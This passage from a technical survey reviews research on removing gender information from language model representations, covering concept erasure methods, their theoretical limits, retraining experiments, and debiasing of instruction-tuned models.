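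They prove that this leakage is limited for two-class tasks, under certain assumptions. One version of the proof requires protection against linear classifiers that output only two fixed probabilities. The four points fail this requirement because of the 75% rule, even though they satisfy LEACE's condition. Another version measures guardedness by accuracy and requires equal numbers of women and men. For example, if no linear classifier can predict gender with more than 52% accuracy, a linear two-class classifier can choose either class at most 4 percentage points more often for one gender than for the other.

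With more classes, the protection can fail completely. Suppose a classifier has four classes, with the weights (3, 3), (−3, 3), (−3, −3) and (3, −3). For a woman at (1, 1), the four scores are 6, 0, −6 and 0, and softmax turns them into a probability of about 0.995 for the first class. Each of the other three points gets its own class in the same way:

| Vector | Gender | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|
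| (1, 1) | female | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | male | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | female | 3 |
| (1, −1) | male | 4 |

The predicted class alone now reveals the gender. Each of the four scores is linear and has the same average for women and men, but choosing the largest score is a nonlinear step. Earlier work had assumed that a linear layer on top of erased vectors could not bring gender back, and Ravfogel and colleagues point out that this argument overlooks the nonlinear step.

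They found the same effect in BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios after erasure with RLACE. They trained a multiclass classifier together with a second classifier that predicted gender from the class the first one chose. Between four and eight classes were enough to recover gender almost perfectly. This shows that a classifier can reveal gender after erasure, but its classes were designed for that purpose and did not correspond to occupations. In their tests on pairs of occupations, classifiers trained only to predict the occupation leaked much less gender information than ones designed to leak it. An occupation classifier with 28 classes has more than enough classes to encode gender, though its training does not directly reward this.

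### Matching whole distributions

Every kind of classifier will fail to detect gender only if women's and men's vectors have the same distribution, which is a much stronger condition than equal means. In the four-point example, dropping the second coordinate achieves this, because both groups are then split equally between 1 and −1. It also removes everything else that coordinate encoded.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, apply this idea to real vectors. Their method, LEOPARD, learns a projection that keeps r of BERT's 768 dimensions and makes the two distributions as similar as possible. It measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy:

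MMD² = mean k(women, women) + mean k(men, men) − 2 × mean k(women, men)

The function k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²) is close to 1 for nearby vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The result is positive if vectors tend to be closer to others of the same gender than to those of the other gender, and it is zero only when the two genders' distributions are identical. In practice, LEOPARD works from samples and sums several versions of k with different widths σ. Saillenfest and Lemberger found that a "cascaded" version, which first applies a form of LEACE to equalise the means, was more effective.

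They compared it with two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, which train a neural network to spread out the vectors within each gender. Both the gender probe and the occupation classifier were MLPs:

| Method | Gender accuracy (%) | Occupation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEOPARD, 250 dimensions | – | 70.1 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1 | 54.1 |
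| FaRM | 58.8 | 55.6 |
| KRaM | 56.4 | 51.4 |
| Guessing | 53.5 | 33.5 |

Projecting the vectors to 50 dimensions with LEOPARD almost eliminates the probe's advantage over guessing, but lowers occupation accuracy by 26 points. A less severe projection to 250 dimensions still makes the occupation classifier fairer, reducing the gap in true positive rates from 0.156 to 0.106. With 50 dimensions, the gap falls to 0.082.

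Which method erases the most gender information depends on whether it is measured by probe accuracy or description length. Sending the gender labels took 2.7 thousand bits with the original vectors, 193.5 thousand after LEOPARD with 50 dimensions, and 236.9 thousand after FaRM. By description length, FaRM makes gender harder to extract than LEOPARD does, even though the trained probe is more accurate on FaRM's vectors. Both methods increased description length far more than CDA in pretraining, which roughly doubled it.

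A method from October 2026 loses much less occupation information. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train two networks together. An encoder network e turns each BERT vector x into a code z = e(x) of 512 numbers, and a decoder network d tries to rebuild x from the code and the person's gender c. The objective is

L = ‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ HSIC(z, c)

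The first part is the reconstruction error. The decoder receives the gender separately, so the code only has to contain the vector's other information. The second part, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures any statistical dependence between the code and gender, linear or not, and is zero only if they are independent. The weight λ sets the balance between the two parts. After training, the code replaces the original vector. The method uses gender labels but no occupation labels.

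Before erasure, a probe predicted gender from BERT's vectors with at least 99.4% accuracy, and occupation accuracy was 80.5%. Simai and colleagues then tried three kinds of probe on the erased codes, where always guessing "male" would be right 53.7% of the time:

| Probe | Gender accuracy (%) | Occupation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP with four layers | 55.63 | 73.31 |
| Support vector machine | 54.30 | 75.40 |
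| Nearest neighbours | 56.80 | 74.80 |

Gender accuracy is 0.6 to 3.1 points above guessing, and occupation accuracy is 5 to 7 points below its original level. At a similar level of gender accuracy, the best previous method, Obliviator, kept occupation accuracy at about 61% with access to occupation labels and 56% without it. Testing with several kinds of probe is important because erasure can work against only one of them. *LEACE* notes that earlier nonlinear methods designed to defeat one family of classifiers often failed against another.

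Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of gender, the code contains no gender information and keeps all other content. Training on a finite dataset only approximates these conditions. On vectors from LLaMA, a larger language model, gender could still be predicted with about 63% accuracy, and occupation with 81%. They report the best of five training runs for every method, including their own, so each looks somewhat better than it would in a typical run.

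A more sensitive test suggests that some dependence remains. Simai and colleagues erased race from two collections of tweets, then tested 20 separate samples of each for any dependence between the codes and the labels. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never detected any. With 5,000, it did so in 13 samples from one collection and 10 from the other. Simai and colleagues did not report this test for gender, but the results show that a code can appear free of the erased attribute in a small sample and still carry a weak signal that is detectable in a larger one.

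Researchers do not know whether complete nonlinear erasure is possible in general. *LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can hide a property from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vectors, unless researchers know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the property could be encrypted in the vector, so researchers could not find the information to remove.

### The cost when gender and occupation are correlated

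Even a perfect method has to give something up. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) calculates how much information an erased vector Z can keep about the original vector X if it reveals nothing about a property A, here gender:

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the vector that remains once the gender is known. The proof assumes a finite number of possible vectors, each belonging to only one gender.

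Suppose there are only four biographies, for a female nurse, a female surgeon, a male nurse and a male surgeon, all equally common. Identifying one takes 2 bits, of which 1 is gender, so a code that reveals nothing about gender can carry at most 1 bit. Giving both nurses one code and both surgeons another reaches this limit and identifies the occupation perfectly.

Now suppose that 90% of the women are nurses and 90% of the men are surgeons. The same two codes no longer hide gender, since 9 out of 10 people with the nurse code are women. The limit is now H(X | A) ≈ 0.47 bits. A code can still reach it by grouping female nurses with male surgeons, and female surgeons with male nurses. Each group is then half women and half men, but the code is useless for telling a nurse from a surgeon. The limit applies to all information about the original vector, whether or not it helps with a particular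 task.

In this example, the two genders have the same pair of frequencies, 90% and 10%, in reverse order. The functions in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* reach the limit when the frequencies match this way. Otherwise, hiding gender completely requires merging some biographies of the same gender or assigning codes partly at random, which loses more information.

Occupation accuracy has a limit of its own. If the erased vectors reveal nothing about gender, any classifier that uses them must predict "nurse" for the same share q of women and men. In the example, the true shares are 0.9 and 0.1. When q lies between them, at least 0.9 − q of the women and q − 0.1 of the men get the wrong occupation. These add up to 0.8 whatever the value of q. With equal numbers of women and men, the error rate is therefore at least 40%, and accuracy cannot exceed 60%, even if the original vectors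 identified every occupation perfectly. For two occupations and groups of equal size, the general rule is

accuracy ≤ 1 − |P(nurse | female) − P(nurse | male)| / 2

Saillenfest and Lemberger likewise warn that strong debiasing must reduce accuracy when the task label and gender are highly correlated. In Bias in Bios, this correlation explains only part of the losses. Occupation accuracy is about 74% with the codes from Simai and colleagues, compared with 54% for LEOPARD with 50 dimensions, yet gender accuracy is only slightly higher with the codes. Most of LEOPARD's loss therefore seems to come from using a projection, which discards whole dimensions and everything they encode. It is unknown how much of the remaining loss of 5 to 7 points is unavoidable.

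Simai and colleagues also simulated erasing a label that is correlated with other content. They generated artificial vectors from three content coordinates and a label, and varied how strongly the label depended on the first coordinate. After erasure, a probe could predict the label no better than chance at any level of dependence. The two unrelated coordinates remained almost fully recoverable throughout. The first coordinate was mostly preserved up to moderate levels of dependence, then became harder to recover as the dependence increased.

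## What happens when a debiased model is given a new classification layer

A debiased encoder may later get a different classification layer, for example when a company downloads it and trains a layer on its own records. The new layer can then use gender information that the old one didn't use. Orgad and colleagues simulated this by debiasing a model for one task, training a new classification layer on the original, biased data, and measuring how much of the bias came back.

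### The retraining test

Orgad and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa to predict occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies. They used four versions of the training data:

- the original biographies
- a subsampled set, which drops biographies until each occupation has as many women as men
- an oversampled set, which reaches the same balance by repeating biographies of the less common gender
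- a scrubbed set, without first names and gendered words such as "she", "husband" and "Mrs"

They trained ten models on each version, using different random seeds. Then they froze each encoder and trained new classification layers on the original biographies, again with ten seeds. The test biographies always included equal numbers of women and men in each occupation.

The main measure starts from the gap in true positive rates (women minus men) for each occupation. Orgad and colleagues then calculate the Pearson correlation between these gaps and the share of women in each occupation in the original training data:

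r = Σ (s_y − s̄)(gap_y − ḡ) / √(Σ (s_y − s̄)² × Σ (gap_y − ḡ)²)

Here s_y is the share of women in occupation y, and s̄ and ḡ are the averages over all occupations. A correlation near 1 means that the model classifies women correctly more often than men in mostly female occupations, and the reverse in mostly male ones. The correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps (dividing them all by ten would leave it unchanged), so Orgad and colleagues also add up the absolute gaps. With 28 occupations, a sum of 2.39 is an average gap of 8.5 percentage points.

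| Training data | Compression | Correlation, before retraining | Correlation, after | Summed gaps, before | Summed gaps, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 2.39 | 2.48 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 1.60 | 2.16 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 2.02 | 1.99 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 2.15 | 2.59 |

Judged by the task alone, subsampling was the best method. It cut the correlation from 0.76 to 0.32 and left accuracy at 86.1%. But compression, which measures how easily a probe learns gender from the vectors, only fell from 4.12 to 3.57, well within the variation between seeds. With a new classification layer, the correlation rose to 0.70, undoing 87% of the improvement. Orgad and colleagues call this superficial debiasing, meaning that the model's outputs change but gender can still be extracted from its representations.

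The models trained on the original data serve as a control. Their results hardly changed, so a new layer does not add much bias by itself.

Scrubbing, by contrast, made gender much harder to extract, raising the number of bits needed to encode a gender label from about 0.24 to 0.59. Almost no bias returned after retraining, though there was also less to return, because scrubbing had lowered the correlation only to 0.70. The retrained scrubbed and subsampled models had nearly the same correlation, so the advantage of scrubbing shows only in its smaller gaps. It is clearest in the sufficiency gap, which compares the true occupations of women and men to whom the model assigns the same occupation. This gap was 5.2 for the scrubbed models, 8.4 for the subsampled ones and 9.7 for the control.

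Oversampling made gender easier to extract than in the control. It reduced the summed gaps at first, but after retraining they were larger than in a model that had never been debiased. Orgad and colleagues suggest that repeating examples encourages a model to learn the correlations in them. More than 90% of the nurses in the dataset are women, so balancing them requires showing the model each male nurse's biography about nine times or more in every pass through the data. That adds up to at least 90 times over the ten passes in this experiment, which may be enough for the encoder to memorise the biography.

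### Why the bias comes back

A simplified example with two occupations shows how a layer can lose and regain a bias while the vectors stay the same. Suppose that 90% of nurses and 10% of surgeons are women, and that gender is independent of the rest of the text once the occupation is known. The best prediction for a biography multiplies the odds from the rest of the text by a factor for gender:

odds(nurse : surgeon) = odds from the text × P(gender | nurse) / P(gender | surgeon)

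Gender multiplies the odds of "nurse" over the other occupation by 0.9/0.1 = 9 for a woman and by 1/9 for a man. If the text fits both occupations equally well, the model gives "nurse" a probability of 90% for a woman and 10% for a man. A linear layer can produce these probabilities with a weight of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 on a coordinate that is 1 for women and −1 for men. In subsampled data the factor is 1, so the best weight is 0. Training on the original data makes the best weight 2.2 again, and the layer can learn it because the representation still contains the coordinate.

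Subsampling removes the reward for using gender, but nothing in the training objective penalises the encoder for keeping gender information. Scrubbing limits how much a later layer can use gender, because the vectors indicate it less reliably. A probe identified gender correctly 90.7% of the time on the original data and 68.8% of the time after scrubbing. If the layer in the example had to rely on guesses with those accuracies, the factor for a woman would be 4.7 on the original data and 1.9 after scrubbing.

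Scrubbing cannot reduce the factor to 1 because biographies contain indirect clues to gender. Orgad and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict gender from the words in scrubbed biographies, deleted the words it relied on most, and repeated the process. Many of these words, such as "software" for men, came from occupations dominated by one gender. Word use also differed by gender within a single occupation. Among nurses, "midwife" pointed to women, and "emergency" and "forces" to men.

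### Changing only the classification layer

In another run, Orgad and colleagues left the pretrained RoBERTa frozen throughout and trained only a classification layer. Compression was therefore 10.12 in every case, and any difference in bias had to come from the layer:

| Training data for the layer | Accuracy (%) | Correlation | Summed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4 | 0.84 | 3.09 |
| Subsampled | 83.1 | 0.16 | 1.62 |
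| Oversampled | 81.5 | 0.44 | 1.55 |
| Scrubbed | 80.7 | 0.81 | 3.15 |

A linear layer trained on subsampled data almost eliminated the correlation, even though its input contained a lot of gender information. Oversampling also worked well here. This fits the idea that oversampling's problem lies in the encoder, since a single layer has far less capacity to memorise repeated biographies than a whole network does.

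Scrubbing had almost no benefit when the encoder was not fine-tuned. A layer trained on scrubbed biographies is not trained on any vectors from texts containing "she", but the frozen encoder still encodes the pronoun's gender in the vectors of ordinary text. The benefit of scrubbing in the main experiment must therefore have come mostly from changes to the encoder.

The two experiments show that bias in a system's decisions can depend on the encoder, the classification layer or both. For subsampling, the results allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. With new layers trained on the original data, the summed gaps were 2.48 for the control encoders and 2.16 for the subsampled ones, a difference of 0.32 due to the encoder. Using the layers that had been trained on subsampled data reduced the sum by another 0.57, to 1.60. The classification layer was therefore responsible for nearly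 two thirds of the improvement by this measure, and for 84% by the correlation. Fully separating the two effects would require testing a control encoder with a layer trained on subsampled data, which the paper doesn't report.

An encoder cannot guarantee that every classification layer added to it will be fair. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that if vectors support accurate classifiers for two different tasks, they cannot also ensure that every possible classifier is fair for both, when fairness is judged by comparing error rates, as the gap in true positive rates does. For example, suppose the vectors allow a perfect classifier for nurses, and someone uses it to find hospital staff. If 60% of the women and 15% of the men who work in hospitals are nurses, it finds 60% of the female staff and 15% of the male staff. The classifier is fair for finding nurses but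 very unfair for finding hospital staff, and the vectors cannot prevent someone from using it for the second task.

### What ordinary fine-tuning does to gender information

Fine-tuning can reduce gender information without any debiasing. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar fine-tuned both sizes of BERT and the smaller RoBERTa to predict occupations, then probed every layer. Compression of gender information fell sharply in all three models, most in the final layers, where it had been highest. In many cases, it fell below that of a randomly initialized network given the same fine-tuning. In the experiment by Orgad and colleagues, fine-tuning on the original biographies likewise lowered RoBERTa's compression from 10.12 to 4.12. Unlike pretraining, occupation prediction doesn't require a model to predict pronouns, so gender information is less useful for the task.

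Zakizadeh and Pilehvar infer that much of the bias in fine-tuned models may come from the classification layer, and they recommend focusing debiasing there. Their experiment cannot establish this, because they did not measure how the model treats women and men or how replacing the layer affects that treatment.

The results from Orgad and colleagues support part of the inference. The frozen run shows that the classification layer largely determines whether a system uses the gender information it receives. But a compression of 4.12 still leaves plenty of gender information available, since encoding a gender label then takes only about a quarter of a bit. Task bias was also lower in the fine-tuned models than with the frozen encoder, with summed gaps of 2.39 against 3.09. There would be no reason to expect this drop if fine-tuning had simply moved the bias from the encoder into the layer, although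 the fine-tuned models were also more accurate, which can narrow gaps by itself. Scrubbing, which acts through the encoder, also limited the bias that a new layer could learn. Debiasing the classification layer is therefore reasonable for a system that will keep that layer, but it does little for an encoder that other developers will reuse.

Developers often fine-tune a reused encoder instead of freezing it. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) tested this on hate speech detection, toxicity detection, occupation prediction and coreference resolution. Its method debiases an encoder on one or more tasks, replaces the classification layer, and fine-tunes the whole model on a new task without further debiasing. The paper reports that the earlier debiasing can still reduce bias in the final model. The effect probably depends on how much the debiasing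 changed the encoder.

### Coreference resolution

Orgad and colleagues repeated the retraining test on coreference resolution, the task of finding which words refer to the same person or thing. They trained RoBERTa-based systems on OntoNotes, a large annotated collection of texts, and tested them on WinoBias, which pairs sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was busy" with the same sentence using "she". The pronoun refers to the physician in both, but only the first version matches the stereotype. They measured bias as a system's F1 score on stereotypical sentences minus its F1 score on anti-stereotypical ones. F1 combines the share of correct links the system finds with the share of its links that are correct.

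One debiasing method removed names from the training data, and the other applied counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) to it.

| Training data | Compression | F1 gap, before retraining | F1 gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.98 | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Names removed | 2.07 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| CDA | 1.50 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| CDA, names removed | 1.54 | 2.4 | 2.9 |

CDA lowered both compression and task bias, and most of the improvement remained after retraining. Removing names slightly raised compression but did not significantly change the F1 gap before retraining. After retraining, the gap was significantly larger than in the control.

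On the biographies, the probe predicts a person's gender, which pronouns often state. In this task, it predicts the stereotypical gender of a profession word with the pronouns hidden, so low compression means that the stereotype itself is hard to extract. CDA in this experiment seems to have weakened the encoder's association between professions and gender, the association that causes errors on WinoBias.

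### Do intrinsic measures predict task bias?

Much debiasing research assumes that a better intrinsic score leads to fairer systems. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption on static word embeddings in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made the embeddings more or less biased, measured each version with WEAT, and trained systems for coreference resolution in English and hate speech detection in English and Spanish. Across hundreds of models, they found no general relationship between WEAT scores and bias in the trained systems. WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with coreference bias for word2vec but none for fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from pieces of the word. For hate speech detection, most comparisons showed no correlation and some showed a negative one. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that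 researchers should not use WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the intrinsic and extrinsic measures often concerned different stereotypes. For example, one WEAT test compares mathematics with the arts, while WinoBias is about professions. They generated 45 versions of the embeddings and took WEAT's words from WinoBias. The rank correlation with coreference bias was between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the standard WEAT lists. For gender bias in hate speech detection, matching the words made little difference, and no correlation exceeded 0.33. They suggest that coreference bias depends directly on links between particular words, while a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech.

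The correlations are high partly because Katô and Miyao adjusted the embeddings using an expanded version of the same word lists, so the versions differed mainly in the associations that both measures test. The result is good evidence that those associations affect coreference, but weaker evidence about embeddings that differ in other ways. An F1 gap of about 0.1 remained even when the WEAT score was zero.

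*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared intrinsic and extrinsic metrics across 19 pretrained contextual models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Few of the correlations between the two kinds of metric were significantly positive. For gender, StereoSet scores had correlations of −0.32 and −0.21 with two measures of stereotyping in generated text. Aligning the measures again helped in some cases. When the researchers replaced the unpleasant words in CEAT, the contextual version of WEAT, with toxic ones, its correlation with toxicity in generated text about different genders rose from 0.21 to 0.91. But its correlations with bias in two toxicity classifiers stayed below 0.2. The 0.91 figure also comes from only 12 models, because the other seven were unsuitable for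 generating text.

Other papers have reached similar conclusions. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) found that many intrinsic measures are incompatible with one another and do not correlate with unfair allocation in tasks. *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* (Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard, 2023) argues that this independence should not be surprising. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that an intrinsic score can change while a model's behaviour stays the same.

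Orgad and colleagues defend compression as a better predictor. They fitted a straight line between compression and each measure of task bias, and report R², the share of the variation in task bias that the line accounts for:

| Measure of task bias | Occupations, before retraining | Occupations, after | Coreference, before | Coreference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 gap | – | – | 0.82 | 0.71 |
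| True positive gaps, correlation | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| True positive gaps, sum | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| False positive gaps, sum | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Sufficiency gap | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

CEAT did much worse. Its R² never exceeded 0.08 for occupations, and for coreference it was at most 0.36 before retraining and nearly zero afterwards.

The rise in R² after retraining on the occupation task comes from a change in the classification layer's training data. Before retraining, a layer trained on balanced data can ignore gender, so the amount of gender information in the vectors is a poor guide to the system's decisions. After retraining, every layer has learned from biased data, which rewards using whatever gender information the vectors contain. Compression then helps predict how much bias will return, though about half or more of the variation remains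 unexplained. However, R² fell for the false positive measure. With DeBERTa, a newer encoder, most R² values also rose after retraining, but none exceeded 0.25.

The coreference values look stronger than they are because the models form two clusters. The two kinds trained with CDA are low on both compression and bias, and the two kinds trained without it are high on both. A line through two clusters almost always fits well, however many random seeds each cluster contains. The results show that CDA affects both quantities, but they are weak evidence that compression would predict the bias of a model debiased in some new way.

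In a follow-up paper, *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) found that the link between compression and task bias also depends on the texts used for probing. When they measured the same occupation models' compression on WinoBias sentences instead of biographies, R² for the sufficiency gap fell from 0.567 to 0.025, and compression no longer correlated with any measure of task bias. Low compression on one dataset therefore doesn't guarantee that an encoder is suitable for use on another.

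Task measures can be unstable too. Orgad and Belinkov tested the same kind of occupation model on the original, unbalanced test biographies and on a subsample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The correlation between the share of women in an occupation and the gender gap in precision (the share of people assigned to an occupation who really have it) was 0.71 on the original set and −0.89 on the subsample. The corresponding correlation for true positive rates was much more stable, at 0.78 and 0.75, but it depends on the source of the shares of women. When Orgad and colleagues took these shares from US labour statistics instead of the training data, the link between this correlation and compression disappeared.

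The two sides of this dispute disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Cao and colleagues compared models that differ in design, size and training text, while Orgad and colleagues compared versions of one model that differ only in how it was debiased. An intrinsic measure is more likely to predict task bias in the second kind of comparison, especially if it tests the same association as the task on the same kind of text.

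### Debiasing that makes a shortcut easier to extract

Debiasing can also cause a model to encode more of the information it is supposed to ignore. Mendelson and Belinkov studied shortcuts in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first. In the usual training data, the second sentence tends to follow if all its words appear in the first, so models learn to rely on this overlap. They fail on a test set called HANS, which includes pairs where the words overlap completely but the second sentence does not follow, such as "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor".

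The debiasing methods train a weak model to capture the shortcut, then use it to direct the main model towards harder examples. One of them, debiased focal loss, multiplies the loss on each example by

(1 − p_b)^γ

where p_b is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct answer and γ sets the strength. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model solves with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one where it manages only 0.2 has a weight of 0.64.

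On MultiNLI, a standard dataset for this task, compression of the overlap information was 1.9 in pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning, and between 3.6 and 4.9 in the eight debiased versions. The debiased versions also did better on the HANS examples that contradict the shortcut, and the best raised accuracy from 38.9% to 75.3%. Increasing γ made the overlap even easier to extract. But on another dataset, SNLI, two methods improved the HANS results while lowering compression, and for negation words on MultiNLI, the models with more extractable shortcuts tended to be slightly less robust.

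Orgad and colleagues note that this contrasts with their own results, where some methods raised compression and others lowered it, and leave the explanation to future work. One likely reason is that the tasks depend on different information. Whether two sentences share their words is of limited use in pretraining but very useful for inference, so fine-tuning makes that information easier to extract. Gender is very useful in pretraining but of limited use for the fine-tuning task, so fine-tuning makes it harder to extract.

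The methods also require different things of the encoder. To answer the HANS examples correctly, a model may need to detect the overlap and then check the word order before relying on it, so Mendelson and Belinkov say that more extractable shortcuts are not necessarily a defect. A model that predicts occupations has no similar need to detect gender, and scrubbing removes most of the words that would let it do so. Oversampling is closer to the focal loss, since both give extra weight to examples that go against the usual association. It was also the only method on the biographies that made gender easier to extract, but neither paper tests whether the extra weight is the cause.

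## Instruction-tuned models: neutral answers and gendered representations

Developers make an instruction-tuned model by pretraining a generative model to predict the next token, then training it on examples of good answers and on people's choices between answers. Asked about a friend who is a nurse, the model may write "they" even though its vectors still associate "nurse" with women. A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time and has no separate classification layer for a developer to replace, but a new prompt can have a similar effect to a new layer because it can lead the model to use information in its vectors that earlier answers did not use.

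### What training on answers rewards

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt x with a good answer y, and lowers the loss

L = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Preference training uses people's choices between answers to build a reward r(x, y) that is higher for the kind of answer they prefer. A common version then maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(new model ‖ old model)

The KL term measures how far the new model's word probabilities have moved from the old model's, and β sets the size of the penalty for that change. Both objectives depend only on word probabilities and have no term for the vectors. The penalty favours small changes to the model's behaviour.

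A model's answers can become neutral while the gender association stays. Suppose that after "My friend is a nurse, and" a model gives "she" a score of 2 and "he" and "they" 0 each. If these are the only options, softmax makes "she" 79% likely and the others just under 11% each. Training on neutral answers might raise the score for "they" to 5. The model then writes "they" about 95% of the time, but "she" is still 7.4 times as likely as "he". If a later prompt rules out "they", the model writes "she" 88% of the time, as it would have before training.

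Training could instead have closed the gap between "she" and "he", which would probably have changed the vectors too. The loss doesn't favour that solution, so experiments are needed to find out whether it happens.

### The same prompts for outputs and vectors

In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) measured a model's answers and its vectors on the same prompts. This avoids the mismatched texts that complicated the earlier dispute over correlation. Each prompt combines a neutral opening, such as "My friend" or "Someone I know", with one item from a group, as in "My friend is a nurse". The researchers used 14 professions and 16 sports, plus four control groups with no obvious link to gender: months, languages, diseases and colours.

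The model continued each prompt ten times. With six openings, that makes 60 continuations per item. A larger Llama model labelled each one female, male or neutral, going only by explicit words such as "she" or "father". The bias score of an item e is

bias(e) = (n_F − n_M) / (n_F + n_M + n_N)

where the three counts are the female, male and neutral continuations. The score runs from −1, when every continuation is male, to 1, when every one is female. The polarization score of a group c then measures how far its items differ from one another:

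Pol(c) = mean over e in c of |bias(e) − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

Here μ is the average bias score in the group. If half the professions score 0.8 and half score −0.8, polarization is 0.8. Subtracting μ keeps a general tendency to write "he" from counting as a stereotype about particular professions. A model that writes "he" for every profession therefore scores 0, the same as a model that always writes "they".

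For the vectors, Bouchouchi and colleagues used the last token of each prompt. In a model that reads from left to right, only that token's vector can draw on the whole prompt. At each layer they estimated a gender direction v of length 1 from the differences between pairs such as "woman" and "man", and calculated

s(e) = mean over the six openings of h · v

The latent polarization of a group is the standard deviation of s(e) across its items, divided by the average length of the vectors. The baseline for values that could arise by chance is the middle 95% of results from repeating the calculation with 200 random directions for each layer and group.

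The baseline would be a weak test by itself, because a direction computed from real words may pick up more variation between real prompts than a random direction. The control groups help address this weakness. Diseases, for example, had about as much spread along the gender direction as along random ones, while professions and sports had much more along the gender direction.

None of these prompts states a gender, so the latent score reflects stereotypical associations, whereas a probe on biographies also picks up factual gender. But the latent score covers only one direction and would miss gender information stored elsewhere in the vectors, the kind Gonen and Goldberg found after projection.

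### Fine-tuning Llama on bias benchmarks

Bouchouchi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 and gemma-7b-it, three small open models from 2023 and 2024. The developers had already instruction-tuned all three, but Llama's continuations were still almost always female for "nurse" and "secretary" and male for "electrician" and "butcher", with bias scores beyond 0.7 in either direction.

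They then fine-tuned each model on more than 12,000 examples adapted from five datasets, including CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet, WinoBias and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a multiple-choice test. Because the models had trained on these questions, better scores on them would have meant little, so the separate prompts were necessary. Although the title refers to alignment, this step used only supervised fine-tuning, and the study does not isolate the effect of preference training.

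The fine-tuning used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a correction to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

B and A are narrow matrices, so the correction can alter a matrix's output in at most r directions. Bouchouchi and colleagues set r to 128, while Llama's vectors have 4,096 numbers. Removing one gender direction from a matrix's output would require a correction in only one direction, so the limit of 128 does not explain why associations survive. Llama's general ability barely changed. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 0.501 to 0.506, and its score for following instructions fell from 0.445 to 0.431.

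The answers became much less gendered. Llama's bias score for "electrician" went from −0.90 to −0.17, which means that the surplus of male continuations, out of 60, fell from 54 to about 10. Polarization in the answers about professions and sports came close to that of the control groups, though less so in Mistral. Latent polarization, measured in the vectors, fell by less and stayed above the random baseline.

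Fine-tuning also preserved the order of the professions. Using Spearman's rank correlation, Bouchouchi and colleagues found that the fine-tuned Llama's latent scores matched the original model's answers about as closely as the original model's own latent scores did. Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences, so this result supports the claim that the pattern remains, but the latent polarization score better measures its strength. When a prompt invites stereotypes, the fine-tuned model expresses the associations again.

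The title's "not encoded" is therefore too strong, because fine-tuning did reduce the encoded associations somewhat, though it reduced the expressed ones much more. The difference is important for anyone who judges the model by its answers, but it doesn't show whether more training or different examples would have reduced the encoded associations further.

### Removing the gender direction while the model writes

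A correlation between vectors and answers doesn't show that the model uses the gender direction when it writes. Bouchouchi and colleagues tested this by ablation, deleting part of a model's internal activity and observing what changes. At every layer and for every token, they subtracted the vector's component along v, the same projection Bolukbasi and colleagues applied to static embeddings. In the original Llama, this lowered output polarization for professions from 0.44 to 0.08, about the level fine-tuning reached.

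Such a large drop is good evidence that the direction contributes to gendered answers, but weaker evidence about stereotypes in particular. The direction comes from words such as "she" and "he", so ablating it also disturbs factual information about gender. Polarization would drop if the model stopped linking electricians with men, but it would drop just as much if the model wrote fewer gendered words of any kind or used one gender for everybody. The study also doesn't report a matching ablation of a random direction, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at every layer.

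### Language exercises and bedtime stories

People rarely ask a chatbot to continue "My friend is a nurse", so Bouchouchi and colleagues also asked for short reading texts for English learners and for bedtime stories, each about one of the 14 professions. Fine-tuning lowered Llama's polarization from 0.28 to 0.08 in the reading texts but did not reduce it in the stories.

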